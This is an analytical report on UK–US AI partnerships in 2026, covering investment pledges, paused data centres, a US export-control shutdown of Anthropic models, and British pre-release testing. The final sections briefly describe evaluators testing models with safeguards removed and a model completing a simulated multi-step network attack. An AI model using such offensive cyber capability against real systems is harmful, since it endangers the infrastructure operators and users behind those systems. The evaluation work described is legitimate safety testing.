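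The British government is putting £45 million into SUNRISE. This is part of £125 million for an AI Growth Zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). The £45 million pays for a British computer that would help British scientists even if the link never worked. The laboratories have announced no joint model or shared budget so far.

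If the link works, the partnership could be unusually equal. Each side brings its own experimental machine, data and computer, so each has something the other needs and could continue alone if the other left.

### What the £31 billion consisted of

The largest figure in the British announcement was the £31 billion that American technology companies were to invest in the country, mostly in data centers and other AI infrastructure. This investment had little to do with joint research. The main amounts the government listed by company add up to about £31.4 billion.

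| Company | Amount announced | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and ongoing operations, 2025 to 2028 |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years of capital spending, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data center capacity and operations, including a site in Scotland |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its British business through 2030 |
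| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centers for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39 million | A larger European headquarters in London |

Microsoft accounts for about 70% of the total. Microsoft (2025) assigned $15 billion (roughly £11 billion) of its $30 billion to building cloud and AI infrastructure, and the other half to running its British operations, including its existing workforce of 6,000 people. More than a third of the £31 billion was therefore Microsoft's running costs, much of which the company would probably have paid without any deal. The four years also began in January 2025, eight months before the announcement, so Microsoft may already have spent some of the money by then.

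Similar questions apply to the other entries. Google's amount includes the work of DeepMind, which it has owned since 2014. AI Pathfinder is a British company, although the government credited the £31 billion to American firms. Salaries and research are real spending, but the £31 billion does not measure the new money that the agreement brought to Britain.

In March 2026 the Guardian also raised doubts about the wider boom, in an investigation into "phantom investments" in British data centers. According to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), the Guardian argued that some of the money might not be new and that some promised jobs were unaccounted for. Capacity also asked whether the projects were simply slow. Data centers take years to build, so an empty site after six months is weak evidence that an investment isn't real.

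The government also projected benefits, for instance that Google's investment would create 8,250 jobs a year at British businesses. Measuring the actual benefit would require counting the jobs and estimating how many of those workers would otherwise have been employed elsewhere.

### Stargate UK and the Loughton supercomputer

Two of the best-known projects have since lost their main American partner, at least for now. Both depended on Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centers and has Nvidia as an investor.

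Stargate UK was the British branch of OpenAI's program to expand its computing power around the world. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), it was to start with 8,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, at sites in north-east England, and could grow to 31,000. OpenAI announced on April 9, 2026, that it was pausing the project. In the statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company promised to go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, but it gave no date. Some newspapers nevertheless described the pause as a withdrawal.

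Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the regulation mainly concerned copyright and suggests that wider uncertainties also contributed to the decision. OpenAI was limiting its spending before a planned public share sale. In The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026), the Conservative science spokesman Ben Spencer accused the government of "courting big tech headlines" while neglecting British start-ups. The government replied that it was still working with OpenAI to expand the country's computing power.

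The government named OpenAI among the investors without giving an amount for it, so the paused investment cannot be subtracted from the £31 billion. The pause does show how little a voluntary agreement binds a company. Computer Weekly traces Stargate UK to OpenAI's memorandum with the British government, and OpenAI changed its plans despite that memorandum.

Nscale planned to build what ministers called the UK's largest AI supercomputer at Loughton, northeast of London, and Microsoft would lease capacity there for Azure, its cloud service. TelecomTV's *US tech giants underpin UK’s digital infrastructure future* reported that the site would receive 23,040 GPUs from early 2027 and have 50 megawatts of power at first. Microsoft confirmed on October 19, 2026, that it had pulled out. Grid officials had reportedly told Nscale that the site would have no electricity until the 2030s, years after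 the GPUs were due to start arriving, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

Microsoft said its decision concerned a single site and that it remained committed to working with Nscale. Nscale is looking for other sources of power and still intends to build at Loughton. The site would cost roughly £2 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). Microsoft was the main tenant, not the builder, so its own £22 billion pledge has not necessarily shrunk by that amount. The loss of planned computing power is clearer. At full size, Stargate UK and the first stage at Loughton would together have held about 54,000 of the 58,640 GPUs that Nscale intended to install in Britain.

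OpenAI cited energy costs and regulation, and Nscale blamed the grid. Neither company blamed the trade dispute that had held up the intergovernmental deal, and closer relations with Washington would not have fixed these problems. Kirkwood adds that the British public largely opposes building the data centers that the deal relies on.

The two decisions probably made little difference to which models British people can use, since ChatGPT and Azure also run from other data centers. Britain mainly lost the prospect of hosting the chips, along with the jobs and modest leverage that hosting brings. Keir Starmer had called Loughton the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", but its main customer was to be an American company, which would have decided what ran on the machines. When Nscale prepared to sell shares in New York, it also warned investors that it depended on a few large customers, namely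 Microsoft and Anthropic, for much of its committed revenue.

### Agreements between governments and developers

Governments often get working tools directly from AI companies. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, lists its agreements with several countries in *Working with governments worldwide to benefit people through frontier AI*. In Britain, it is developing a prototype with the government to help officials decide planning applications, and it does safety research with the AI Security Institute (AISI). It also agreed to advise the British and American governments on how scientists can use AI, in support of the Technology Prosperity Deal.

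In Singapore, Google worked with the government on a fine-tuned model that detects scams, and it has a broader program in health, education and worker training. Whether Singapore could keep the scam detector running without Google depends on which model was fine-tuned. Google publishes the weights of some models, such as its Gemma family, but not those of its strongest models. The South Korean partnership has the more general aims of advancing innovation and supporting local talent.

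The planning tool has a target of helping to cut decision times by 50%. To find out whether it meets this target, officials would need to compare similar applications with and without the tool, and check whether faster decisions led to more mistakes or appeals. Even halving decision times might not lead to more homes if builders were short of money or workers.

Scientific uses have produced firmer evidence. Google DeepMind supplies tools to the US Department of Energy's laboratories in a program it values at $40 million. Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind partners with DOE for AI-driven science* reports early results confirmed by laboratory experiments, including new uses for existing drugs and predictions of how microbes resist antibiotics. If Google later stopped the service, scientists could still use these findings, for example by testing the drugs.

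OpenAI's agreements are more varied and include the British memorandum, the subscriptions for citizens in Malta and the data center in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025 to explore how its model Claude could improve public services. In January 2026 the company announced that it would help build an assistant for the government's website, starting with support for people looking for work. Like the planning prototype, the assistant could reach the public much sooner than a new research program, because officials only have to adapt an existing model.

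### Useful tools and reliance on their suppliers

Speed is the best argument for these agreements. A ministry that wants to sort thousands of documents this year can't wait for a national model, and few governments could hire the engineers to build one. The company's staff also know what the model does badly, which may save officials from expensive mistakes. According to Microsoft, Vodafone extended the company's AI assistant, Copilot, to 68,000 employees after a pilot found savings of four hours a week. This is a supplier's account of one private customer, and saving time doesn't necessarily improve service, but a government could run the same kind of pilot within months.

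The case is also financial. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* argues that Britain cannot raise enough capital to help its start-ups grow. It calls Nvidia's planned $2 billion for British AI start-ups much needed, but warns that it raises questions about dependence on the United States. American money may keep a British company alive but also lead to its sale. The paper's examples of promising British companies that ended up in American hands include DeepMind, which Google bought for £400 million in 2014, and the quantum computing company Oxford Ionics, which an American competitor bought in 2025.

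Critics worry more about what happens once the tools are in place. Tech Policy Press' *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy* describes a growing number of American companies with technology embedded in British public infrastructure. Lomas, in *The power politics of AI*, warns that Washington could use an AI "kill switch" as leverage over Britain, and argues that the size of the American investment makes it hard to leave. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist whom she interviewed, questions the wisdom of letting a foreign power control sensitive data, and advises the government to "always have alternative modes of running systems".

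How much this matters depends on what users still have when a service stops. OpenBind's users have the data and the weights, and a laboratory that has confirmed a prediction about a drug can keep using that result. A planning office that needs a hosted model for every application cannot process them once the service stops, unless it has kept its old procedures or paid for a second system. Véliz's advice makes most sense for services, such as hospitals, that could not easily go back to working by hand, though a backup takes money and staff time, which reduces the savings that made the tool attractive.

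Britain has agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may be able to switch suppliers if one raises its prices or ends a product. Having several suppliers gives it much less protection against the American government, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and Google DeepMind has an American owner.

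## How foreign access to American models was cut and restored in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. The company withdrew the models from all its customers, including Americans, and restored them after the department lifted its order 18 days later. The US government had never before used export law to stop people from using an AI model. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and other allies discussed ways around the ban, so the case is direct evidence of how much a partnership with Washington protects an ally's access when American officials decide to cut it off.

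### Project Glasswing and the executive order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The partners were to use it for defense in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic later said it would add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported. Members included healthcare, communications, power and water organizations, and they scanned their own computer systems for weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

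A foreign water company in the program therefore had early access to a model with few restrictions. It had this access because Anthropic chose the program's members, not because of any agreement between governments.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the same day Anthropic announced the wider program. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of powerful models. The agencies were to build a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattacks and cyber defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer would give the government such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it, and would choose those partners together with the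 government.

The order does not mention foreign governments or organizations. Its examples of institutions that might get help, including access to these models, are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A hospital in an allied country could become a trusted partner because the order does not define the term, but nothing in the order entitles it to that status.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary review could miss important models if their developers declined to take part. Trump also ruled out using the order's section on model releases to create a mandatory license. That limit applies only to that section, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its separate powers over exports.

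### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to get a government license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

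The letter restricted the models by place and by nationality. Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States or to release it to a foreign national inside the country, such as a Canadian in Boston on a temporary visa. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such controls might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

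Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. It announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would keep working. Taken literally, this includes Mythos Preview, so foreign Glasswing members may have kept access to that older model.

The immediate damage is hard to measure. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. But the model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have relied on it heavily. The ban would have been much more disruptive if hospitals had used the model for a year.

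The shutdown affected both American and foreign customers, so Americans had as much reason to want the models back. A future shutdown may not affect both. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the ban to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, the company could carry out a similar order and still serve Americans at home, and foreign users would lose some powerful allies inside the United States.

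### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Its rules also cover some transfers that never cross a border. If an American company shows controlled technical plans to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export.

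New export rules normally go through public notice and comment, which takes time. The department can avoid the delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on it immediately. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two legal authorities in his letter, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. This regulation fits badly with a worldwide ban, since most of the people affected are unlikely to work for those services. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using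 it against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

A more basic doubt is whether anything was exported. When someone in London uses Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and only the answer comes back. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest example of controlled technology, but a control on weights alone would apply to foreign employees who work with them directly, not to ordinary users.

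The department had previously advised that remote use of software is not an export, as long as the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use. The lawmakers who voted for it presumably thought the department lacked this power.

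Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible answer that remote use might transfer part of a model's technology, even though no weights move. A foreign laboratory could send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. The essay objects that skilled engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of slow and difficult copying does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make remote access to a model one.

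Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory under which some individual answers could count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. This seems more plausible, since the answer does reach the user. But it would justify blocking dangerous answers better than harmless ones, such as a summary of a letter. To justify blocking both, the department would have to argue that the company's filters were too weak to tell them apart.

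The legal objections are strong, but they did not help anyone while the ban lasted. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, filed a lawsuit on June 23, only a week before the controls ended. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before challenging it, so the government can stop a service for some time even if a court might eventually rule against it.

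Other parts of the government had little chance to object. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had already asked the department about its new use of export controls in a letter dated June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

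### The British request and the G7 summit

Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, according to a New York Post report that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). An administration official told the Post that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical". A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a special arrangement for Britain. Both sources were anonymous, so these reports do not amount to a formal refusal, but no exemption followed.

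Britain had as good a claim to access as any ally. On June 16 a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's testing institute, AISI, had been among a handful of organizations with access to both models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI had helped look for risks in the models, but British defenders then could not use them. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, warned that the ban affected defense, because armed forces now use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity.

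The American official had a point. If a model is dangerous because anyone can get past its safeguards, exempting Britain would add possible attackers without fixing the model. But the same reasoning applies to Americans, and the letter left those in the United States free to use it. American officials evidently trusted American users more, or thought they could prosecute them more easily. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials expected any relaxation to apply globally, as it eventually did.

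The G7 leaders met that week in Evian-les-Bains, France. On June 15, representatives of several countries talked to Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. One of its sources said the partners could be countries or companies. If a country were the partner, its government could perhaps choose which hospitals and power companies got a model, whereas if only companies qualified, American officials could choose them one at a time.

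A White House official would say only that the administration was in open communication with its allies and wanted to resolve the security concerns. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI. They also met the heads of the leading American companies. RUSI found nothing conclusive on access in the outcome, and reports that the leaders and executives did not discuss the order when they met. Washington and Anthropic made more practical progress when they began working on a way to judge how serious a flaw in a model is.

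### The return of the two models

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex to a new letter. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that the department had examined the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the public model, remained under the original order.

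Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* that the permission also covered foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic itself. A French engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, while the same engineer at a French hospital could not. The government was willing to trust foreigners inside an American organization it had approved, so it is difficult to read the arrangement as a judgment about foreigners as such.

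The department ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. No country had to apply for its own exemption. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, was slower to reach foreign defenders, and foreign organizations still had to be admitted before they could use it. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on June 30 that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its wider group of Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. On July 1 the European Commission was still hoping to get Mythos through the program and was relying on OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

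Anthropic changed its safeguards and made four commitments to the US government in the announcement:

- It will give government evaluators expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will quickly report serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
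- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared but voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic describes these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It does not call them conditions for lifting the controls, though Lutnick had mentioned a commitment to cooperate on releases when he eased the order on June 26. The department presumably gave them weight, but it kept the power it had used, and Axios reported that it could withdraw access again when it saw fit. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

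The company said it hoped its cooperation with Washington might become a template for coordination between countries. For the moment, though, the commitments were to the US government, and other governments, such as Britain's or Japan's, would have to negotiate their own.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the August framework

OpenAI's experience suggests that the administration's new role extended beyond its quarrel with Anthropic. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the government's first request to an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

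OpenAI agreed. Fortune (2026) noted that the company called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's treatment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch bad news and wrote that the company had planned open access. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders and "global partners". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited release began.

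This delay affected most Americans as well as foreigners, so it is weaker evidence of discrimination against allies than the Anthropic order, but better evidence of the government's power over model releases. The government did not need to send OpenAI a letter with penalties, because OpenAI had just seen how such a letter had affected a competitor.

By mid-July the government also had a say in who could use models early. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), citing CNBC, reported that the government now had to approve Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners and OpenAI's list for a similar program, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. If they were right, a foreign bank that wanted to join Glasswing needed approval from American officials as well as from Anthropic.

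In early August, the administration reportedly completed the framework required by the June order, but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or even who had access to the text. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described similar uncertainty about membership in the trusted partner program. An applicant can't easily prepare for requirements it has not seen, and preparing is probably harder for a foreign organization with no lobbyists in Washington.

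### The security case and the charge of secret licensing

The administration based its case on the fact that a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how well Fable 5's safeguards prevented such misuse. Officials treated a reported weakness as serious, while Anthropic called it minor.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, presented the order as a reluctant last resort. In Rozenshtein's summary of his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts also described a narrower aim of keeping the Chinese government from getting access to Mythos. That aim would explain why the department used a rule about foreign military intelligence, but it would explain the ban on Britain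 only if officials thought China could get access through British users, or that Anthropic could not tell British and Chinese users apart.

This argument has some merit. A government that waits for a proven attack before restricting a cyber tool may act too late, and a temporary ban does less harm than a serious attack on a power grid. Mayer Brown is skeptical of the legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

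Anthropic replied in its June 12 statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It also warned that applying the Fable 5 standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a government power to block dangerous models only days before the letter arrived, which makes the reply more credible than a demand for no regulation would have been.

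More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, objected for a different reason, arguing in an open letter described by The Next Web that the ban made it harder to find and repair software flaws. They also pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 remained freely available, and they considered Anthropic's models only somewhat better. If they were right about the gap, the order took a tool from allied defenders without taking much from attackers. A ban on a model far ahead of all others would deprive attackers of more.

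The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the delay to GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework amount to licensing without published standards. It fears favoritism as well as mistakes. In its hypothetical examples, a president lets one political party's organization use a new model before an election but keeps it from the other, or holds up one company while approving its competitor. Adam Conner wrote both the think tank's article and the later one on the framework's open questions, so the two are not independent criticism.

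Others with less political stake share part of the concern. HSF Kramer considers the review voluntary on its face but warns companies that not taking part carries a significant risk, because the government can impose export controls suddenly. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to set standards and a defined process if Washington intends to switch models on and off.

It is reasonable to classify the agencies' tests. If they were public, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But those risks don't justify classifying the rules for choosing partners or the process for appealing a refusal, since a ministry in Seoul could read those without learning how to attack anything.

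### What allied governments wanted

Allied governments drew different lessons from the shutdown. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about critical infrastructure that depends on a single provider. His warning supports having a backup regardless of who caused the failure, since a technical fault or a bankruptcy could also take a model offline.

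Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the decisions so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Emirates had already accepted American export conditions, but his complaint suggests that this had not given the country a role in setting them.

The European Commission pursued access to American models, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said European legislation was not up for negotiation. He looked forward to more talks with Anthropic, and a European delegation was in the United States to plan a dialogue that would cover frontier models. In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the European Union and several European governments had already joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative. They apparently saw no better way to influence Washington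 than to keep cooperating with it.

The order also strengthened the case for European and British plans to build independent models. A government can pursue such plans and still seek American access, at least if it can afford both.

### Did partnership make any difference?

A single American department stopped foreign use of two frontier models in one evening. No foreign government could keep that access open, and neither could Anthropic, which had the weights, the servers and strong commercial reasons to continue. This is strong evidence that the department had the power to withdraw access, however a court might later have ruled on the law. Anthropic also had some of that power, since it chose to cut off Americans as well.

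Japan is a better test than Britain of whether partners get better treatment, because trade disputes had held up Britain's technology deal. Japan's deal with Washington had been in effect since October 2025, with no condition about trade, yet Japanese users lost both models along with everyone else. The department exempted no country in its first letter, gave American institutions priority on June 26, and lifted the controls for foreigners in general on June 30. As far as public evidence shows, partners did not regain access earlier than other countries.

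Allied pressure may still have helped end the ban for everyone. Lutnick decided to relax the order eleven days after the first talks with him in Evian. But American customers also wanted the models back, Anthropic was negotiating and changing its safeguards, and Rozenshtein thought the government feared that a long ban would weaken confidence in the American AI industry. Outsiders have no good way to separate these influences.

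It is also unclear how often this will happen. The Congressional Research Service's chronology, updated in mid-October, lists no further export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic was an unusual target. It had been fighting the Pentagon since February over its refusal to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparably capable models. If the feud explains much of the order, customers of other companies face a smaller risk.

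However, OpenAI had a contract with the Pentagon and still had to delay a release. Officials can still use the same legal method, and future models will probably be better at cyberattacks, which gives them more reason to use it. A hospital cannot estimate its chance of losing a model next year from one episode, but the episode shows that notice could be less than two hours, so a plan made after the order arrives would come too late.

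The power that the department used came from a 2018 law and from the location of the leading companies. Both predate the technology partnerships, so the partnerships did not create it. Countries with and without a deal lost the same models on the same evening. Blaming partnerships for the concentration of control would require evidence that a government gave up another supplier or its own project because of its agreement with Washington, and the events of June provide none. The Congressional Research Service instead reports renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology.

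Control shifted that summer from American companies towards the US government, which gained earlier access to models and a say in who else could use them. Partner governments gained no comparable role. According to Conner, it was still unclear in October whether the August framework allowed developers to share their models with foreign governments.

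## What partner governments are allowed to test before release

British officials were testing unreleased American models well before the White House took an interest in who received them. In April 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes, now called AISI and CAISI, agreed to test advanced models together and exchange staff. They also agreed to share access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Neither institute had a frontier model, so each could share only what a developer had supplied.

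Later that year the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before their general release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. British access was incomplete even without any American interference. The British institute relied on commitments companies had made at an AI summit in Britain in November 2023, and some companies did not keep them. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that a House of Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

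### What testers get and who sees the results

The developer supplies the model, often in a version that the public never gets. A commercial model may refuse to write an attack program, but a tester learns little from the refusal about whether it could write one with the safeguards off. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, on May 5, 2026, reports that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. It announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use secret information that they could not send to a company's servers.

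By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the renegotiated agreements as "updated MOUs", so they take the same form as many agreements between governments.

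British testers have had similar access. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let both institutes examine their safeguards and help strengthen them, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. In April 2026 AISI published the results of its tests on Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Some were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text, and others simulated longer attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is public, so governments with no testers of their own can use it.

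Many other results stay private. CAISI convenes a taskforce of national security experts from several agencies, who may join in the tests and give feedback. Developers can choose whether to use CAISI's findings to improve their products. In Britain, the government will not confirm which models AISI has access to. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", according to Hansard. He had disclosed in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models since it opened, but without knowing how often developers refused access, that figure is weak evidence of how much of the frontier AISI covers.

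Neither institute can delay a release. Testers can warn the developer, who may fix the problem, or they can warn their own government. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the White House's request. British ministers have never publicly obtained a similar delay.

### The hold on British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organizations on September 1, 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not received the model before its release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) states that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, but it did not explain why it had left out AISI. British officials feared that American developers were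 becoming protectionist. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, so Mythos 5.1 could still have looked like an exception.

That became harder on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, says Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The administration official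 told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the request to cover these models. If so, it was already too late for AISI to test them before release.

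On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind and that American developers could again give AISI their unreleased models. The report credited private lobbying by Narayan and named Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day Narayan said publicly that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). On December 3 the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*). He named no models and did not mention the interruption in September.

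Some of this is well established. Anthropic announced that only American organizations had Mythos 5.1, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Two ministers have said on the record that AISI tests models before release. The White House request is likely but less certain. An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, and the American official defended the policy instead of denying it. But nobody has published the request, so its date, wording and scope are unknown. Butcher describes it as an order that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Other reports call it a request and do not establish that Anthropic received it before September 1.

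The reasons for the reversal are the least well-supported part of the story. The Telegraph's account flatters a British minister, and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The administration may also have finished securing its systems, or decided that British tests were useful to it.

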